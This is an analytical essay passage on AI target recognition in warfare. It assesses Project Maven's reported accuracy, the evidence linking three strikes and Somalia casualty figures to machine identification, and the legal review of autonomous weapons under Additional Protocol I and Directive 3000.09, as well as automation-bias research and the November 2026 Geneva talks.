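None of the accounts defines "accuracy" or "success", which could mean recall, precision or the share of objects put in the right class. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that Maven was about 80% accurate for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in the early period in Somalia. Both could be true, because a detector that finds 80 of 100 objects and raises 100 false alarms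 has a recall of 80% even though 56% of its reports are wrong.

The operators' behaviour suggests that false alarms mattered most to them. The software processed each video frame separately, so its marks flickered on and off, and it marked nearly everything. Analysts in Somalia very quickly stopped using it (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Manson). In this period the software labelled clouds as flying school buses, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and in Afghanistan a year later it mistook trees for people.

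The comparison with soldiers also has gaps. Bloomberg gives no human figure for snow, so its report doesn't show how much harder snow makes the task for people. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had no human baseline and struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people. The 84% figure for soldiers seems to be an exception, but nobody has published the images or time limits behind it.

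If the 60% and 84% are both recall, the way soldiers use the software matters a great deal. Soldiers who only check its suggestions can find at most 60% of the tanks, fewer than they would find by searching for themselves. If they search the same images as well, and their misses are unrelated to the software's, the two together find

$$1 - 0.40 \times 0.16 \approx 0.94.$$

The misses probably coincide to some extent, so the true figure would be lower. Maven's supporters argue instead that software can search areas far too large for people. Finding 60% of the tanks in one area yields more than finding 84% in another if the first area holds more than 1.4 times as many tanks.

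People still have to check what the software finds. At ten wrong detections per square kilometre, a search of 100 km² produces 1,000 wrong detections. One analyst, spending ten seconds on each, would need almost three hours to reject them all. That may be acceptable for a daily survey of a front line, but if a weapon chose its own target from the same output, nobody would check the detections before it attacked.

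The fall from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines is the clearest published sign of distribution shift in a military system, but objects and background changed together, so it doesn't show which caused the fall. The evidence from Ukraine is somewhat better. The Americans gathered new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain their algorithms. The scores began to recover, so the tanks must have been visible in the images and the old networks had missed them. Manson gives no final score.

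Recovery took time. Russia invaded in February 2022, but by Kraus's account the corps was not frequently passing locations to the Ukrainians until May. The algorithms did not cause all of that delay, but it still suggests that an army should expect its recognition software to perform worst in the opening weeks of a war in a new place.

Some individual results favour the machine. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. That speed could save lives. But the team chose the video knowing it showed a shepherd, and the account doesn't include the number of false alarms the software raised on similar footage. A fair test would include many videos with nobody in them.

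### What failed in three recorded strikes

Before blaming distribution shift for a death, an investigator has to establish that a recognition system was in use, that its output was wrong, that the error came from a difference between the training conditions and those on the day, and that a correct output would probably have prevented the death. The public record doesn't establish all of this for any of three much-discussed strikes, and what is missing differs from one strike to the next.

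On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed a 19-year-old student and two men in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that the drone was heading for a petrol station when it crashed into a wall and exploded. According to Ukrainian officers, drone experts and investigators, people had programmed it to fly to the station and then choose its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. Officials say they found the types of target in its code.

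The drone was therefore not looking for people, and nobody has suggested that it mistook the three for propane tanks. The reason it hit the wall is unknown. It may have failed to detect the wall, misjudged its position, locked onto something behind the wall, or had a fault unrelated to perception. One Ukrainian expert says its makers trained it in virtual reality, so a difference between simulated and real images may have caused the crash, but no published evidence favours that explanation over the others. Better recognition might not have spared anyone, because a drone that found its target would have exploded among propane tanks at a petrol station.

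The claim that the drone was autonomous rests mainly on Ukrainian findings. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas, and the group of about six that flew that day sent no radio signals. The code is stronger evidence, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates wouldn't need an antenna either, but officials have not published the code. Nvidia confirmed that photographs from two recovered drones showed its product. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the New York Times article. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

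**Barisha, 2019.** During the American raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, helicopters attacked a vehicle near this Syrian village. A farm labourer named Barakat lost an arm, and two of his friends died. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, uses Manson's book to describe Maven's role. It reports that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then ordered the attack.

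If that is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the error was judging the vehicle to be hostile, and a box labelled "vehicle" doesn't show whether it is. A detector with perfect recall would have led to the same strike. Accurate detection may have made the strike possible, since the observers hadn't noticed the vehicle.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review opened after NPR's reporting. Shabibi treats the vehicle that Maven detected as Barakat's, but no public log confirms that they were the same vehicle or shows what else the commander knew.

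On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 170 dead, mostly students. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports about 120 children killed. The New York Times, citing US officials, reported that an investigation had found the United States responsible.

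The reported causes are mostly failures of record-keeping and review. After an investigation, the Los Angeles Times blamed ageing target databases and an overlooked note that the site was a school, according to The Decoder's summary in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Newsweek's sources also cited ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

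On these accounts, the error at Minab came from an outdated database entry, not from machine perception. A detector that located the building perfectly would only have helped the missile hit it. The case resembles concept shift because the correct label for the place no longer matched the recorded one, but the fix is to update the record rather than retrain a network on more images. Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public maps and flag any conflict for a person to check.

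The speed of targeting could still connect Minab to AI. The United States struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people work on targets at once, and planners had probably chosen some long before, so this average doesn't show how long people spent on each target. But if software produces targets faster than people can check the records behind them, an old error in those records is more likely to get through. That would be a failure of the process around the software, and it could happen even if the detector never made a mistake.

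### What the Somalia figures can show

Airwars has also looked for an effect across many strikes. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017, and Shabibi's analysis compares the two years before with the two years after. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Airwars recorded 64 alleged American strikes before and 153 after, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79.

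The threefold rise in deaths combines an increase in strikes with an increase in deaths per strike:

$$\frac{79}{25} = \frac{153}{64} \times \frac{79/153}{25/64} \approx 2.39 \times 1.32 \approx 3.2.$$

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the increase in the number of strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher rate, and a single very deadly strike could account for all of them.

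The share of strikes that killed or injured civilians rose from roughly 1 in 7 (about 9 of 64) to more than 1 in 5 (a little over 30 of 153). The difference is 6 or 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance alone could have produced it.

The increase in strikes is surely real, but Maven is not its only possible cause. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes and made more use of contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each. Shabibi acknowledges such factors and argues that the increase is also consistent with Maven's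 aim of finding more targets faster.

The operators' early rejection of the software further weakens the case against Maven. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it, and came to use it only over time, with help from a contractor. The two years "after Maven" therefore include an unknown period when the software was not helping anyone choose targets.

Even if Maven were proven to have had an effect, distribution shift would not necessarily be the cause. Its first models were trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so Somalia was one of the places where the conditions of training and use were most alike. The high rate of wrong detections there seems more likely to reflect an immature detector than a change in conditions.

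The analysis better supports its more modest claim, that there is no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. If the software had sharply cut civilian deaths, some sign of it should appear in the figures, unless the looser rules hid the benefit. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare strikes that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that didn't, but the Pentagon classifies which strikes used it.

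### How little evidence links a death to distribution shift

No public account of these strikes establishes that anyone died because a recognition model was used in conditions unlike its training data. Such deaths are plausible, because a system whose success rate falls from 70% to 30% in a new country will make many errors there, and a person or a weapon may act on some of them.

Claims that AI would have saved lives face the same difficulty. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul, carried out without Maven, killed ten civilians. Kraus reports that a member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone video sooner. Nobody can check this without running the software on the footage from that day, and on footage of many justified strikes to see how often it would have raised a false warning.

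The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that they are rare. After the Uber crash in Tempe, investigators could read the car's changing labels from its log and publish them. But Maven has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, and the military rarely discloses which strikes used AI. There are also fewer staff who might find such a case. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported in 2026 that the Pentagon had cut the team that assesses civilian casualties for its Middle East command from ten people to one.

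## Deciding whether a weapon may rely on machine identification

Before a weapon may pick out its own targets, a reviewer decides whether an army may field it and for which uses, and a commander decides whether to launch it in a particular attack. Suppose a drone circles an area searching for mobile rocket launchers and dives on the first one it recognises. Its makers tested it over dry farmland in summer. In January, a commander wants to send it over snowy fields near a village, where a launcher may be hiding and where lorries about as long as a launcher carry grain.

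The summer tests don't show how often the drone would mistake a lorry for a launcher in snow. The commander may have no time to find out, so the reviewer has to decide beforehand which uses of the drone the test results justify.

### The legal duties

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the main rules on choosing targets. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

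Under the duty of distinction, attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objects, and they must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. The protocol also prohibits attacks with weapons that can't be directed at a specific military target, which would arguably include a drone that strikes lorries as readily as launchers. Under the duty of proportionality, even an attack on a real launcher is unlawful if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage.

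The duty of precaution concerns how attackers reach these judgements. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Many states take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military needs. If a second drone with a live camera is overhead and the launcher isn't about to fire, attackers can feasibly look at the vehicle first. If rockets are already falling on a town, they may have time for less checking. The duty also covers the choice of weapon, so a commander can't easily excuse a failure to check by saying that the drone had no radio link.

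None of these rules sets a permitted error rate. Commanders are judged by the information reasonably available to them, so a strike on a lorry isn't automatically a violation. With machine identification, that information includes whether anyone has tested the detector in similar conditions. A figure of 95% from summer is little evidence of how the detector will perform in January, and an identification of unknown reliability is a poor way to verify a target. The argument that an untested detector is better than no check at all is reasonable over an empty stretch of sea but weak near a village.

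### Weapons review and Directive 3000.09

Article 36 of the protocol requires each party that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers usually consider the weapon's normal or expected use. A rifle's expected use is much the same everywhere, but a finding about the drone means little unless reviewers specify the ground cover, light and civilian traffic where it is expected to operate. The article prescribes no tests and doesn't require states to publish their findings. Only a minority of states are known to carry out such reviews regularly.

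The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes "appropriate" as a flexible term, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve every target.

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which can be a particular formation of tanks but not a model of tank. The drone in the example is therefore autonomous, even though a person launched it and told it to look for launchers.

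Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify, among other things, that:

- tests assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions;
- someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the use that could cause failures;
- engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour;
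- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming weapons don't need this senior review, and neither do semi-autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but gives no figure. It makes one official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability but doesn't set any. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DoD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, so outsiders can't infer the thresholds from past decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for transparent reviews and few waivers, and pointed out that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which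 has used armed drones.

These rules may also be changing. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell on 3 September, so anyone applying the January 2023 text should check whether it has been replaced. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would protect American and allied forces if a revision shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the phrase about human judgement into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, but would not define it, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

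### When a change calls for a new review

Under the directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. After smaller changes, testers check that critical safety features still work. The word "substantially" leaves room for dispute. If the approval for the drone says "farmland", an army could argue that a field under snow is still farmland, even though Project Maven's reported accuracy on tanks halved in snow. An approval should therefore name the conditions that affect a detector, such as ground cover, light, sensor and viewing angle, and the civilian vehicles likely to be present.

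Retraining is harder to regulate. An army needs to retrain its networks quickly in a new war, as Maven's poor start in Ukraine showed, and the directive requires tests to confirm that algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new data. But a retrained network can match the old one on an ordinary test and still do worse in snow. A full senior review of every new version would be too slow, but without any review, the army would be relying on test results from the old network.

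A workable compromise is to approve the retraining procedure together with a fixed test. The testers would keep a sealed set of images from every approved condition, with limits on misses and misidentifications at the weapon's threshold. A retrained version that passed could enter service in those conditions, but one meant for snow would also need new images of snow. To show with 95% confidence that the drone mistakes fewer than 1% of lorries for launchers, the testers would need about 300 independent encounters without a mistake. An army could film many of these over its own snowy roads, if similar lorries drive there.

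A weapon sometimes needs a new review even though nobody has changed it. If fighters start to carry rockets in grain lorries, the old images and labels no longer show which lorries are military. Testers at home can't discover this from their archive, so units in the field have to report it.

CSIS argues that the directive's definition should expressly cover software that chooses targets and assigns them to weapons, as well as the munition itself. Otherwise an army might carefully review a missile but not the program that picks its targets, which could change every month. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that less change is needed and favours tightening the existing definitions.

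### Limits on place, time, target and weather

A commander can make the same detector much safer by restricting where it searches. Suppose $c$ civilian vehicles and $m$ launchers enter the search area each hour. The drone recognises a share $r$ of the launchers and mistakes a share $f$ of the civilian vehicles for launchers. If it examines each vehicle once and keeps searching until it attacks something, the chance that it attacks a civilian vehicle is

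$$P(\text{civilian}) = \frac{fc}{fc + rm}.$$

The table uses one launcher an hour and the illustrative error rates from the earlier example of a drone that moved to a dusty region.

| | 30 civilian vehicles an hour | 1 civilian vehicle an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions ($r$ = 0.90, $f$ = 0.02) | 40% | 2% |
| Dust ($r$ = 0.60, $f$ = 0.06) | 75% | 9% |

The drone is safer in dust on a nearly empty road than in clear air on a busy one. An army may improve safety more by closing a road to civilians than by using a better detector, provided civilians know about the closure and can obey it.

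A time limit works differently. With a limit of $T$ hours, the chance of hitting a civilian vehicle becomes

$$\frac{fc}{fc+rm}\left(1 - e^{-(fc+rm)T}\right).$$

On the busy road in familiar conditions, a 15-minute search has a 13% chance of ending in an attack on a civilian vehicle and a 19% chance of ending in one on a launcher. For a two-hour search, the chances are 38% and 57%. The shorter search does less harm, but the ratio of wrong to right attacks is two to three for both. A time limit improves that ratio only if the commander starts the search at the right time, for example in the few minutes after radar has traced a rocket to the area. A time limit also leaves less time for the weather or the traffic to change.

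Limiting a weapon to certain types of target helps when those targets look unlike anything civilian, so a warship at sea is a better candidate for machine identification than a pickup truck. Weather limits are easy to write but hard to enforce, because the weather at the target may differ from the weather at the launch site, and runtime monitors often fail to detect the change.

An abort function works only if someone or something notices the error. The directive requires a weapon to end an attack or get an operator's input if it can't complete the attack within its set time, area and other limits. But armies often want autonomy because jamming cuts the radio link. Without the link, the drone has to abort by default when it reaches a limit, and nobody can stop it from attacking a lorry that it has labelled a launcher with high confidence.

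### Whether people catch the machine's errors

The most popular safeguard is to have a person confirm each identification. In the earlier example, 70% of the vehicles that a drone flagged were military, and firing was justified only if a second source of evidence was at least 21 times as likely to label a military vehicle "military" as to label a civilian vehicle that way. If that source were a person who confirmed every real target, the person would have to reject at least 95% of the wrong identifications. In the dusty region, where the required ratio was 495, the person would have to reject 99.8%.

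Experiments suggest that people often fall far short of this. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students watched gauges in a simulated flight while doing other tasks. The gauges were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. An operator who let through 65% of the drone's wrong identifications would raise the share of correct ones only from 70% to about 78%.

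*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) used a task closer to targeting. Eighteen people had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy. Correct advice made them faster. When the aid was usually right, its occasional errors reduced the accuracy of their decisions more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised the information. This is a problem for relying on human confirmation, because a better detector may make its operator worse at catching the errors that remain.

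In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), volunteers saw a quick series of images marked as enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images without its mark, identified it and decided whether to fire. A robot gave an opinion, which was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers changed their identification in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They couldn't look at the marked image again, so they had reason to doubt their memory. An analyst who can zoom in on a video for several minutes should do better.

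Training affects how much people trust machine identification, but not in a simple way. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a person or an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore lead people to rely on AI too much.

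A well-documented wartime case fits the experiments. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew, after the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide, and that the classification criteria covered such missiles from around the world when they should have been tailored to the threat from Iraq.

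An army could measure how well its operators catch errors by inserting known civilian vehicles among the software's suggested targets and counting how many they reject. It could also ask operators to identify a vehicle before they see the software's label, which keeps their errors more independent of the software's. Neither step helps much if the operator has only a few seconds and habitually presses "accept". Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The directive exempts a weapon from the senior review if its operator selects each target. The weapon must still pass tests, but the directive sets no minimum for how many wrong suggestions its operator must catch.

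### The argument over lawfulness

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, called on states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and all autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use where civilians are present. It also proposed that people supervise these weapons and be able to intervene in time.

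The case against unpredictable weapons rests on the legal duties, because a commander who can't foresee what the drone will attack can't judge whether the attack is proportionate. Weapons aimed at people raise a further problem. The law protects anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and civilians unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting, but a box labelled "person with rifle" doesn't show whether any of these protections applies. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to leaving a decision about someone's life to sensors and software.

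Opponents of a ban compare such weapons with what armies use now. Half of all shells from a gun land within a distance called the circular error probable (CEP), and the chance that one lands within a distance $R$ of its target is roughly

$$1 - 2^{-(R/\text{CEP})^2}.$$

If the CEP is 100 m, which is plausible for unguided artillery at long range, only 0.7% of shells land within 10 m of the launcher. The gunners would need to fire about 145 shells to expect one that close. Firing that many into a village would probably kill many more civilians than using a drone that picks the wrong vehicle 30% of the time. The United States made a broader version of this argument in a 2018 paper on the humanitarian benefits of such technology, written for the Geneva talks. The roboticist Ronald Arkin adds that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to save itself, so it can wait until the identification is more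 certain.

The comparison with shells favors the drone less than it seems to. If the launcher stood in open fields, most of the 145 shells would fall on soil, whereas the drone's errors would tend to hit vehicles. Gunners also have tables that predict how widely shells scatter in a given wind, but nobody has such a table for a detector in an untested kind of snow. And because a commander must choose the least harmful feasible weapon, the drone should be compared with the best alternative available. If that is a drone whose pilot can watch the target on video, it is also better than the shells, and it has Arkin's advantage because the pilot's life isn't at risk.

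People misidentify targets. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and killed all 290 people on board, although the ship's system had recorded that the aircraft was climbing. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place. Ramos, who led the platoon, authorised fire at the wrong location, and two American soldiers were wounded. He thinks software that flagged contradictions between the sources might have helped.

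Ramos nevertheless opposes letting machines decide in close ground combat. He accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them, but argues that they cannot, even in principle, judge intent in a crowded street. His own case doesn't settle this, because it shows that human judgement fails when all the inputs point to the same wrong answer, and a machine given those inputs could easily have failed the same way.

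### What a better detector would change

Much of the argument from brittleness depends on how accurate detectors are now. Suppose a new detector recognised 99% of launchers and mistook 1 in 5,000 civilian vehicles for launchers, in snow as well as in summer. On the busy road, the chance that the drone attacked a civilian vehicle would fall from 40% to 0.6%. In tested conditions, the drone's effects would be predictable enough that the ICRC's first ban should no longer apply.

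The army would still have to prove the figure. Showing that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 5,000 takes about 15,000 independent encounters with civilian vehicles without an error, and the army would need that many in each condition for which it wants approval. A good detector is more likely to pass, but the test requires just as many encounters. Opponents would also keep looking for conditions that the testers missed.

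Other objections would remain even if the detector labelled every object correctly. The launcher may be parked beside a school, so someone still has to weigh the civilian harm. A commander can do this before launch only if the weapon's search is short and confined enough for them to foresee who will be nearby. And if fighters travel in ordinary lorries, correctly labelling a vehicle as a lorry doesn't show whether it is carrying fighters.

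Attacks on people are the hardest case to decide. Software may learn to recognise raised hands or a white flag, and the best image models have already done as well as people at naming objects in many distorted pictures. But whether a man who has dropped his rifle is surrendering or reaching for another depends on what he intends. Ramos treats machines' inability to judge intent as permanent. It seems safer not to assume that a machine can judge intent until it has demonstrated this against people who are trying to deceive it.

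The ethical objection doesn't depend on accuracy. If it is wrong for a weapon to kill someone without a human having decided on that person's death, it is still wrong when the detector makes no errors. Critics reply that a gunner who shells a trench doesn't decide on individual deaths either. The two sides disagree about whether choosing a place and a time is enough of a human decision, which testing can't resolve.

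### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and acts only by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead told an expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. They will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted, according to the legal news service Jurist.

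Russia and the United States opposed a binding mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers such weapons. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), at about two in the morning on the final night, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

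Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating one or were open to it. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, but the ICRC regretted that it did not include a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The mandate also leaves the content open, including how much human control a weapon needs. Governments don't yet use the same wording for this, and a weapon could satisfy one version but not another. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

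Løvold, who favours a treaty, points out that the process lets either Russia or the United States veto any later move towards binding rules under the convention, and thinks willing states will have to negotiate elsewhere. States have already negotiated treaties outside the convention to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though neither Russia nor the United States has joined them.
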